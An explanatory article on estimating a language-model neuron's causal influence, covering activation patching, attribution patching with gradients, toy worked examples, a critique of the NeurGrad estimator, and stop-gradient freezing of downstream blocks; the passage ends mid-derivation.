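# Gradient-based methods for estimating a neuron's causal influence on model outputs

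## What is a neuron's causal influence, and how is it measured by intervention?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs in terms of the numbers inside it. This often involves causal attribution, which means finding which internal numbers a given output depends on, and how strongly. In a language model, the smallest of these that researchers usually study individually is a neuron's activation. A neuron has a causal influence on an output if setting its activation to some other value, while keeping the input fixed, would change that output.

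Researchers can measure a neuron's causal influence by changing its activation and running the model again. This takes one run per neuron, and large models have many neurons, so researchers also estimate the influence from gradients, which a single backward pass computes for every neuron. This section covers the intervention first because its effect is what the gradient methods estimate.

### Neurons and the residual stream

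Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer represents each token as a vector, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which uses several attention heads to bring in information from earlier token positions. It also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately.

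Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture from this angle: at every position there is a running sum, the residual stream, and the blocks take turns adding to it. For the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, one layer does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

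After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block. The block multiplies the residual-stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix (the down-projection) to get back to the size of the residual stream. A neuron is one of the values just after $g$. If $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, then

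$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u \, w_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot v_u)$$

where the vectors $v_u$ and $w_u$ come from the two matrices and stay the same for every input. So a neuron contributes a fixed vector times a single varying number. Change $n_u$ by $\delta$ and the residual stream at that position changes by exactly $\delta w_u$. Anything else that happens to the output happens because later parts of the network now receive a slightly different sum.

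The same neuron has a separate activation at each token position, and patching experiments treat each copy as its own unit, or node.

### A pair of prompts and a metric

Testing what would happen if a neuron took a different value requires choosing that value, which usually comes from running the model on a second prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on causal attribution at scale, uses a pair of prompts that makes a good running example. The clean prompt, on which the behaviour of interest occurs, is "City: Barcelona", a new line, and "Country:". The model should continue with "Spain". The corrupted prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing, so the correct continuation is "China". Each place name is a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position.

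Because the prompts differ in only one token, most of the model's computation is the same on both. A neuron that responds to the "City/Country" layout has about the same value in each run, so swapping one value for the other has little effect. Activations at positions before the city name are identical, since each position in this kind of transformer receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Swapping activations between these prompts can therefore identify neurons that respond to *which* city is named, but it misses those that determine that a country name should come next, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

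The neurons that the experiment picks out depend on which pair of prompts it compares. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian shows where the model handles the language.

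The metric is the single number, computed from the model's output, whose change the experimenter measures. For the city pair the natural choice is the logit difference, the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China". Another common choice is the log probability of "Spain". The two are close relatives. Writing $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$,

$$\log p(\text{Spain}) = z_{\text{Spain}} - \log \sum_t e^{z_t}$$

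and the sum on the right is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another. The difference in log probabilities *is* the logit difference.

The subtraction makes the logit difference more specific than log probability. A neuron that raises the logits of all country names equally doesn't change the logit difference, though it would raise the log probability of "Spain". Log probability also changes little once the model is nearly certain of the answer. For reasons like these, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. They note that its main weakness is that it rises just as much when the wrong answer's logit falls as when the right answer's logit rises.

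Raw probability is a worse choice than either. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also cannot go below zero, so it can hide negative effects when it is already low. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched an attention head already known to work against the correct answer. The correct answer had a probability of only 0.03 in their corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the head fell short of their detection threshold. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference.

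Kramár and colleagues nevertheless report their results in (negative) log probability. The logit difference depends on the choice of wrong answer, which may not mean much when several completions are plausible. They add that the logit difference is linear in the final logits and so might make a gradient-based estimate look better than it is. This concern is reasonable because their paper tests such an estimate.

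### Activation patching

With a prompt pair and a metric in hand, activation patching for one neuron at one position goes like this:

1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record the metric.
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt and store the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again. When the computation reaches the neuron, overwrite its activation with the stored value, then let everything downstream compute as usual.
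4. Subtract the metric in step 1 from the metric in step 3.

The result is the patch effect. If the logit difference is 5.0 on the clean run and 4.2 after the patch, the patch effect is −0.8. The minus sign means that the neuron's clean value raised the logit for "Spain" relative to "China". Surveying the model means repeating steps 3 and 4 for each neuron at each position.

In the notation of causal inference, following Kramár and colleagues with slightly different letters, the patch effect of a neuron $n$ is

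$$I(n) = m\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corr}})))\big) - m\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ and $x_{\text{corr}}$ are the clean and corrupted inputs, $M(x)$ is the list of the model's logits on prompt $x$, and $m$ is the metric that reduces those logits to one number. $n(x)$ is the neuron's value when the model runs on $x$. The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. $\text{do}(n \leftarrow v)$ means forcing $n$ to the value $v$, regardless of its usual causes, and leaving every other rule of the computation in place.

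Measuring a neuron's causal influence requires changing its activation, because a neuron can correlate with an output without affecting it. For example, a neuron might be highly active on every Spanish city, and so correlate with the answer "Spain", even though nothing later in the network uses it. We would have to patch the neuron to discover this, since its activations alone wouldn't reveal it. Language models suit such experiments unusually well because we can run the same input twice, with and without the intervention. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020), an early application of this approach to neurons in language models, points out that a medical trial can never show what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug.

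The patch effect measured on a single pair of inputs applies only to that pair. To make a claim about a behaviour in general, researchers average the effect over many pairs. This average can hide a neuron's influence on specific inputs. For example, a neuron that matters a lot for one particular name and not at all for the others ends up with a small score.

### Other replacement values, other questions

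The value that overwrites the neuron need not come from a matched prompt, and the run that receives it need not be the clean one. The common variants correspond to different counterfactuals:

| Intervention | Value the neuron receives | Run | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Clean | What if the neuron added nothing at all? |
| Mean ablation | Its average over some set of prompts | Clean | What if it carried no information about this prompt? |
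| Patching, corrupted into clean ("noising") | Its value on the Beijing prompt | Barcelona | What if this neuron alone behaved as though the city were Beijing? |
| Patching, clean into corrupted ("denoising") | Its value on the Barcelona prompt | Beijing | What if this neuron alone behaved as though the city were Barcelona? |

These interventions can produce very different effects for the same neuron on the same prompt. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3.0 on the Barcelona prompt, 1.0 on the Beijing prompt and 2.8 on average, then zero ablation on the Barcelona prompt changes the activation by 3.0, patching from Beijing by 2.0 and mean ablation by 0.2. Even if the metric responded linearly to the activation, the largest effect would be fifteen times the smallest.

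Setting part of a network to zero can cause damage unrelated to the task being studied, because later parts may rely on its average value as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, picks the last word of certain sentences. Each sentence introduces two people, say Mary and John, and then has John giving a drink to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They also found that setting parts to zero gave noisy results in practice, so they used mean ablation, which removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant.

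The choice of reference prompts is important when an intervention replaces an activation with its average over those prompts. In every test sentence in "Interpretability in the Wild", one name appears twice, so an average over those sentences would have kept information about the repetition. The paper instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

The more general worry is that an artificial value puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda found tentative evidence for this when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors. On clean sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, the attention heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the prompt was corrupted by replacing one real name with another, the heads behaved the same way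 with the names swapped. When it was corrupted with noise, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other.

This is the main reason to take replacement values from a real, closely matched prompt. Even then, mixing one activation from that prompt with thousands from the original may create a combination that no real prompt produces. Zero ablation is still used when no matched prompt is available. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for studying reward models (the models that score answers during training) and offers zero ablation for that case, with a warning that its values are out of distribution by construction.

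The direction of patching also matters, because noising (corrupting a neuron in a clean run) and denoising (restoring its clean value in a corrupted run) can identify different neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two toy circuits. In the first, a later component produces the right answer only if neurons A *and* B both have their clean values. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one does not restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. In the second circuit, A *or* B is enough. Noising finds neither, because the other neuron is still enough, and denoising finds both.

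Roughly, noising tests whether a neuron's clean value is necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Restoring a neuron late in the network can be sufficient even when earlier components are indispensable, because the neuron's clean value already reflects their computation.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that the baseline is the clean run for noising and the corrupted run for denoising. Zhang and Nanda use denoising and divide the change from the corrupted run by the gap between the two runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The patch effect $I(n)$ defined above uses noising and omits this division.

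### Total, direct and indirect effect

Overwriting a neuron adds some vector $\delta w_u$ to the residual stream. That vector can stay in the stream until the unembedding matrix and shift the logits there. It can also change what later attention and MLP blocks add to the stream, since they take the stream as input.

A neuron's direct effect is the change it causes in the metric through the residual stream alone, measured by changing the neuron while holding the output of every later block at its clean value. The indirect effect is the change it causes through later components. The total effect covers all routes. Activation patching measures the total effect, since step 3 lets everything downstream recompute. Kramár and colleagues treat the total as roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which can have opposite signs.

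Many neurons have a direct effect of zero because of the model's architecture. The prediction depends on the residual stream at the final position, and only attention moves information from one position to another. Even if a neuron at the "Barcelona" token is crucial to predicting "Spain", it can influence that prediction only indirectly, through a later attention head that carries its contribution forward.

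The literature does not use "direct" and "indirect" consistently. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which sends a changed activation along chosen routes only, and used it to find attention heads with a direct effect on the logits. When measuring this effect, they hold the other attention heads fixed but let MLP blocks respond, so it includes some of what the definition above counts as indirect.

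Vig and colleagues instead treat an edit to the prompt as the cause, for instance replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that". The outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which this edit raised from about 0.14 to 13.1. The neuron is a mediator between the edit and the outcome. Its indirect effect is the part of the change that passes through it, which they compute by leaving "nurse" in place and giving the neuron the value it would have had with "man" (a corrupted-into-clean patch). Kramár and colleagues would call this the neuron's total effect, except that Vig and colleagues measure a proportional change rather than a difference.

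### Circuits

Researchers are usually less interested in a single neuron than in the set of model components that together produce a behaviour. A proposed set of this kind, with the connections between its components, is called a circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task, and the tests they devised for it have become standard.

Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains when everything *outside* the circuit is ablated. The full GPT-2 small model had an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name. Mean-ablating all the attention heads outside the circuit reduced this by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the behaviour.

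A faithful circuit can still leave out half the story. Imagine a model that works out the answer twice, in two parallel circuits, either of which is enough. One of them alone would score perfectly on faithfulness. Completeness is the check for this: ablate the circuit *itself* and see how much of the behaviour survives in the rest of the model. If a lot survives, the proposed circuit was missing something. (GPT-2 small really does have backup heads that step in when the usual ones are ablated, an instance of what later work calls self-repair.)

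Wang and colleagues ask for more than this. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the whole model. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, they want

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small, meaning that the circuit and the full model should suffer alike from the loss of the same parts. Setting $K = C$ gives back the simple check. There are far too many subsets to try them all. Subsets chosen at random, or by removing a whole family of similar heads, gave small gaps. A greedy search for bad cases found gaps as large as 3.09, most of the original 3.56, so the circuit passed the easy tests of completeness and failed the hard one.

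That circuit contains no neurons, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout. They did find that knocking out any one MLP block after the first did little harm, while knocking out all of them together left the model unable to do the task. Something in those blocks therefore matters, and identifying it would require examining them neuron by neuron.

### The cost of patching everything

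Measuring every neuron's effect by intervention is impractical in a large model. Each patch takes one forward pass, a run of the model from prompt to logits, and measures the effect of one neuron at one position. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion of these neuron-position pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, or about 2.6 million neurons at each position. At a thousand forward passes a second, patching them all would take a month for one pair of prompts. Averaging over a hundred pairs would take a hundred times as long.

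Even the full sweep would only measure each neuron's effect separately, and the effect of patching several neurons together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Testing every pair of nodes in the Chinchilla example would take more than $10^{18}$ forward passes.

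Attribution patching avoids the sweep by estimating all the single-node effects from gradients, which leaves the forward passes for checking the neurons at the top of the list. The gradient of the metric with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the metric changes as the neuron's activation moves a tiny distance from its present value, with everything downstream free to respond:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial n} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{m\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x) + \epsilon))\big) - m\big(M(x)\big)}{\epsilon}$$

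If the gradient is 0.4, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit difference by about 0.004. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this gradient for every neuron at every position in a single pass from the output back towards the input.

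## How does a gradient estimate the effect of patching a neuron?

A gradient describes how the metric responds to a tiny change in a neuron's activation, but patching usually changes the activation by more than that. Attribution patching therefore assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the neuron's clean value to its corrupted value.

To derive the estimate, fix the clean prompt and the model's weights, and treat the metric as a function of one number, the value $v$ that we force on neuron $n$:

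$$f(v) = m\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow v))\big)$$

Everything downstream of the neuron recomputes for each $v$. Write $n_{\text{clean}}$ and $n_{\text{corr}}$ for the neuron's values on the two prompts. The patch effect is then exactly $f(n_{\text{corr}}) - f(n_{\text{clean}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by the straight line that touches it there:

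$$f(n_{\text{corr}}) \approx f(n_{\text{clean}}) + (n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}})\, f'(n_{\text{clean}})$$

Subtracting $f(n_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves the attribution patching estimate:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_{\text{clean}}}$$

The effect of patching a neuron is estimated by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, computed on the clean run. This estimates the total effect because the gradient includes the neuron's influence through all later components.

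The estimate is exact if $f$ is a straight line between the two values. If $f$ is smooth but curved, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)(n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}})^2$ for some $\xi$ between them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also gives an error that scales with the square of the change in activation. When that change is small, halving it cuts the error to about a quarter.

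Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean run, as above, to estimate the effect of patching in corrupted values (noising). In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted run to estimate the effect of patching in clean values (denoising). Each version makes a linear approximation around a different run, so the sizes of their errors can differ.

### A worked example

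Consider a toy network in which a neuron $a$ affects the metric $M$ directly and through two later neurons, $B$ and $C$:

$$M = a - 0.8B + 0.5C, \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(a - 0.5), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

ReLU is a common nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Suppose $a$ is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input.

| | $a$ | $B$ | $C$ | $M$ |
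|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| After patching $a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The patch effect is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$.

The estimate uses the gradient at $a = 2$. Near that point, $B$ rises one for one with $a$ while $C$ stays at zero, so the gradient is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The activation difference is $-2$, so the estimate is $-2 \times 0.2 = -0.4$. It has the right sign, but its magnitude is a third too large.

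The error comes from $B$ and $C$ switching on or off partway through the change, which the gradient at $a = 2$ does not account for. As $a$ falls from 2 to 1, $M$ falls by 0.2, as the gradient predicts. Below 1, $C$ becomes active, and $M$ *rises* by 0.15 as $a$ falls to 0.5. Below 0.5, $B$ is inactive, and $M$ falls by another 0.25. These changes add up to $-0.3$.

The error depends on the corrupted value. If it were 1.5, the estimate would be exact. If it were 0.5, the true effect would be $-0.05$ and the estimate $-0.3$, six times too large.

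The estimate also depends on where the patch starts. In Nanda's direction, it starts at $a = 0$, where the gradient is 0.5. We therefore estimate that restoring $a$ to 2 would raise $M$ by 1.0, but it would actually raise $M$ by 0.3.

### Why three passes score every neuron

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every neuron's activation.
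2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every neuron's activation again.
3. Starting from the metric on the clean run, backpropagate to get the gradient for every neuron.

All that remains is one subtraction and one multiplication per neuron.

One backward pass is enough because of the chain rule. A neuron's gradient is the sum, over the components that take it as input, of each component's own gradient times its sensitivity to the neuron. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, so by the time it reaches a neuron it has already computed the gradients of everything later. In the toy network, it first finds that the gradient of $M$ is $-0.8$ for $B$ and 0.5 for $C$. It reuses both to find the gradient for $a$:

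$$1 + (-0.8)(1) + (0.5)(0) = 0.2$$

Computing the gradient for the earliest neuron therefore also produces the gradients for all the others. In activation patching, however, the model must recompute the downstream activations for each patch, because each patch changes them differently.

Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes roughly as much compute as four forward passes. He estimates that patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL would take 30,000 times as much. That model has about 307,000 neurons at each position, so the same arithmetic gives a factor of nearly 8 million for patching every neuron. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair to activation patching, because an experimenter could, for example, patch whole layers first and then patch the individual components of only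 the layers that matter.

The gradient depends on the clean prompt and the metric but not on the corrupted prompt, so testing a second corrupted prompt against the same clean one takes only one more forward pass. Changing the metric requires a new backward pass.

Linearity also makes the scores additive within a layer, so an MLP layer's score at one position is the sum of its neurons' scores there. In the toy network, $B$ scores $(-1.5)(-0.8) = 1.2$ and $C$ scores $(1)(0.5) = 0.5$. Their sum, 1.7, is the exact effect of patching both while leaving $a$ alone. As Nanda points out, scores do not add across layers. Adding the score for $a$ would count some of the same influence twice, because the gradient for $a$ already includes its effect through $B$.

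The estimated effect of changing two neurons in a layer is always the sum of their separate estimates, so the method cannot detect an interaction between them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit where either neuron A or neuron B is enough to produce the behaviour, patching both would break it. But the estimate for each neuron could be zero, in which case the combined estimate would also be zero.

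Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over many prompt pairs. A neuron with estimates of $+0.5$ on one pair and $-0.5$ on another then scores 0.5 instead of zero. The averaged score no longer shows which way the neuron pushes the output, but a neuron whose effect changes sign between prompts isn't overlooked.

Since researchers go on to patch the neurons at the top of that list, Nanda worries more about false negatives than false positives. Patching will reveal if an unimportant neuron got a high score, but researchers will miss an important neuron that scored near zero because they won't patch it.

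### Four scores that use a gradient

Papers use several gradient-based scores for neurons, and they correspond to different counterfactuals. The toy network gives a value for each:

| Score | Value in the toy network | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | 0.2 | Change in $M$ per unit of $a$, for tiny changes |
| Gradient × activation | 0.4 | Fall in $M$ if $a$ were set to zero |
| Gradient × activation difference | −0.4 | Change in $M$ if $a$ took its corrupted value |
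| Gradient with respect to a weight (here the −0.8 that multiplies $B$) | 1.5 | Change in $M$ per unit of that weight, for tiny changes |

The gradient alone does not estimate the effect of any particular patch, because it does not depend on the replacement value. Ranking neurons by gradient favours those to which the output is most sensitive, whether or not their activations differ between the prompts. For example, a neuron with a gradient of 2 and an activation difference of 0.01 has an estimated patch effect of 0.02, while a neuron with a gradient of 0.1 and an activation difference of 3 has an estimated effect of 0.3.

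Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates the effect of zero ablation. Setting the neuron to zero changes its activation by $-n$, so the first-order estimate of the change in the metric is $-n \cdot \partial m / \partial n$. Researchers often drop the minus sign and read the score as the neuron's contribution. In the toy network, this score has the same size as the attribution patching score only because the corrupted value of $a$ is zero.

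The two scores can differ greatly on real prompts. Suppose a neuron responds to the "City/Country" layout and has an activation of 3 on both the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. Its gradient times its activation may be large, but its attribution patching score is zero. Conversely, if a neuron is inactive on the Barcelona prompt and active on the Beijing one, its gradient times its activation is zero, even though patching in the Beijing value might change the answer.

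A weight gradient concerns a different intervention altogether: changing the model. To see how it differs from a neuron's gradient, recall that neuron $u$ adds $n_u w_u$ to the residual stream, where $w_u$ is its vector of down-projection weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the MLP block's output at one position. Then, at that position,

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial n_u} = w_u \cdot g, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial w_u} = n_u \, g$$

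If a neuron's activation is zero, the gradients for all its down-projection weights are also zero, even if activating the neuron would change the metric a lot. The model also uses the same weights at every position and on every prompt, so changing one alters its behavior everywhere, whereas a patch changes a single activation in a single run. Training uses weight gradients, but Nanda stresses that attribution patching holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to activations.

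The phrase "neuron gradient" can be confusing because in Captum, a software library for attribution, it means the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to the network's *inputs*. This gradient measures how the inputs influence the neuron rather than how the neuron influences the output.

### History of the method

The Taylor approximation was used to prune networks before it was used to interpret language models. Engineers prune a network by removing parts so that it needs less compute, and they want to predict how much each removal would raise the loss without testing it. Removing a part sets its output to zero, so gradient times activation gives a quick first-order estimate. Kramár and colleagues credit the approximation to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017), who worked on image networks, and to Nanda's 2022 write-up. Nanda replaced the zero with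 an activation from a second, matched prompt, so that the approximation estimates the effect of activation patching instead of removal.

### Is a single neuron's effect close to linear?

Nanda justifies the approximation by arguing that a patch makes a small, local change to the model. He reports that it works decently for small activations, such as an attention head's output, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. By this reasoning, the approximation should also suit a single neuron, which is smaller still.

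Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested whether a model's output changes linearly as a single neuron's activation is shifted. For each model, they selected 1,000 factual prompts with one-token answers that the model got right. They shifted a neuron's activation by amounts from $-10$ to 10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer each time. This takes about 100 runs for one neuron on one prompt, so they tested only a sample of neurons. Their main analysis covers three versions of BERT, a 2018 model from Google that fills in missing words, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters).

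They call a neuron linear if the absolute correlation between the shift and the change in probability is at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2 in either direction. They checked 100 neurons per prompt, with only 200 prompts for the largest model. Between 88% and 96% of neurons were linear in the BERT models, and between 92% and 97% in the Llama 2 models. The correlations weakened as the range widened but stayed strong on average at $\pm 10$.

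For each neuron, they also fitted a straight line through the origin to the shifts and the resulting changes in probability. They call its slope the neuron empirical gradient. This gradient summarises the neuron's effect over a range of values, whereas backpropagation gives the slope at a single point.

These results support the linear assumption for most neurons over moderate changes, but they are weaker evidence for attribution patching than the percentages make them seem. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the errors in individual patches can be large. The toy neuron $a$ would pass the test, because shifting it by up to 2 in either direction from its clean value gives a correlation of about 0.97 with $M$ and a fitted slope of 0.16. But the gradient overstates the effect by a third when $a$ is patched to 0, and by a factor of six when it is patched to 0.5.

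It is also unclear how well the sample represents neurons in general. The main text describes sampling neurons at random, but an appendix that repeats several of the same percentages describes them as the neurons with the largest gradients. The choice may matter. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga compared the two selection methods in an earlier report on the project, *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*. For the 1,000 neurons with the largest gradients, the average correlation was close to 0.99 within $\pm 2$ in all six models. For randomly chosen neurons in Llama 2, however, correlations grew stronger over wider ranges.

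Those neurons have tiny effects, and the report suggests that noise hid them. The absolute gradients of all neurons summed to 0.36 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with about 130 in the smallest BERT, which has far fewer neurons.

A range of $\pm 2$ is wide enough for some neurons but not for others. In the smallest BERT model, activations on a typical prompt ran from $-0.17$ to 4.83, with a mean of $-0.04$. Most neurons were therefore close to zero, and a realistic patch would change them by less than 2. But patching can change the most active neurons by more than 2, and those may be the ones researchers care about.

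Zhao and colleagues also shifted many neurons at once, each in the direction they expected to raise the probability of the correct answer. The change in probability became less predictable as they added neurons, so the linear assumption is safer for one neuron than for a large group. With 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation was still at least 0.7 in both models they tested. For shifts of up to 2, it stayed above 0.8 in the smallest BERT model and above 0.5 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

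### NeurGrad

Measuring an empirical gradient takes many runs, so Zhao and colleagues propose a cheap estimator called NeurGrad. It multiplies the ordinary gradient from backpropagation by the sign of the neuron's activation:

$$\text{NeurGrad}(n) = \frac{\partial p}{\partial n} \times \text{sign}(n)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The formula leaves the gradient unchanged when the activation is positive and flips its sign when the activation is negative.

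NeurGrad came from comparing gradients with the empirical slopes. Their sizes agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.96 between absolute values, but their signs often differed. With signs included, the correlation was about $-0.9$ in the BERT models and ranged from $-0.20$ to 0.30 in Llama 2. NeurGrad raised the correlation to 0.81 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and above 0.99 in the other five models. On that Llama 2 model, NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds, while integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, took 19 seconds.

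The need for a sign correction is puzzling. If the probability is a nearly linear function of the activation, its slope at one point should have the same sign as its slope over a range and almost the same value. Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity by a Taylor expansion whose slope is the plain gradient, without any sign factor.

One possible explanation is that the experiment moved activations away from zero rather than upwards. For a negative activation, this would reverse the measured slope and give exactly the NeurGrad formula. It would also explain why the models differ. Most activations in BERT are slightly negative, so most slopes would be reversed, while the more even mix of signs in Llama 2 would give a correlation near zero. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the paper does not describe the intervention that way. The formula in the earlier report adds to the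 doubt because it has an extra minus sign. With mostly negative activations, that version would leave most gradients in BERT unchanged, so it could not turn a correlation of $-0.9$ into one near 1.

Attribution patching should therefore use the plain gradient. The activation difference already gives the direction of the change, and an extra sign factor can flip the sign of a correct estimate. Suppose $M = 0.2a$, with $a = -2$ on the clean input and $-1$ on the corrupted input. Patching in the corrupted activation raises $M$ by 0.2, and the gradient times the activation difference gives the same value. Substituting NeurGrad for the gradient would give $-0.2$.

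## What does freezing or unfreezing downstream layers show about a neuron?

The gradient used in attribution patching adds up a neuron's effects along every route to the output. In the toy network it was 0.2, and we can't tell from that total alone that the direct route contributes 1 and the route through $B$ contributes $-0.8$. We can separate the routes by freezing later layers. With every later attention and MLP block frozen, the gradient gives only the neuron's direct effect. Unfreezing a block then adds the routes that pass through it, so the change in the estimate shows how much of the neuron's influence depends on that block.

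### The procedure

Deep learning libraries provide a stop-gradient operation (called `detach` in PyTorch). Applying it to a block's output leaves the value unchanged but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The model therefore computes the same activations and logits as before, and only the gradients differ. In pseudocode:

```
def score(neuron, unfrozen):
    run the clean prompt up to and including the neuron's MLP block
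    for block in later_blocks:
        update = block(stream)
        if block not in unfrozen:
            update = stop_gradient(update)
        stream = stream + update
    gradient = backpropagate from metric(stream) to neuron
    return (neuron.corrupted - neuron.clean) * gradient

unfrozen = {}
previous = score(neuron, unfrozen)        # direct effect
for block in chosen_order:
    add block to unfrozen
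    current = score(neuron, unfrozen)
    contribution[block] = current - previous
    previous = current
```

One backward pass scores all the neurons in a layer at once, as in ordinary attribution patching.

A neuron at the "Barcelona" token has no direct effect, so its score stays at zero until the unfrozen blocks connect that token to the final position. The procedure also gives a rough idea of where in the model the information moves.

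A separate backward pass for each block would be slow in a deep model, but one order of unfreezing needs no extra passes. Suppose we start with the last block and work backwards. Once we have unfrozen block $k$ and everything after it, the blocks between the neuron and block $k$ are still frozen, so a change in the neuron reaches the input of block $k$ unaltered. The estimate is then

$$(n_{\text{corr}} - n_{\text{clean}})\; w_u \cdot g_k$$

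where $w_u$ is the neuron's output vector and $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream entering block $k$, at the neuron's position. Ordinary backpropagation computes $g_k$ for every $k$ on its way back to the neuron, so we only have to store these vectors. This shortcut requires that nothing rescales the stream between blocks. Modern models meet that condition because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, they normalise the input to each block instead.

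### Freezing activations is different from freezing weights

In training, "freezing a layer" usually means excluding its weights from updates. Engineers often do this to fine-tune only part of a model. Gradients still pass through the frozen layer so that earlier layers can be trained. If we froze the weight of $-0.8$ in the toy network, the gradient for $a$ would still be 0.2. A stop-gradient on $B$ would raise the gradient to 1.

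Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of freezing in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split a small language model's weight matrices into many simple pieces, then search for the pieces that matter for one prediction. During this search, they freeze all the model's weights and train only the numbers that control how strongly each piece may be ablated. The gradient must pass through the frozen weights to reach those numbers. But when they measure how one piece affects another, they use stop-gradients to block the routes through other pieces.

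### The gradient as a sum over paths

Stop-gradients can separate routes because a gradient is a sum over paths. A path is a chain of connections from the neuron to the output, and it contributes the product of the slopes along the chain. This holds for any differentiable computation. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, credit the result to Bauer (1974). For a neuron $n$ and metric $m$, it reads

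$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial n} = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(n, m)} \; \prod_{(j,k) \in p} \frac{\partial v_k}{\partial v_j}$$

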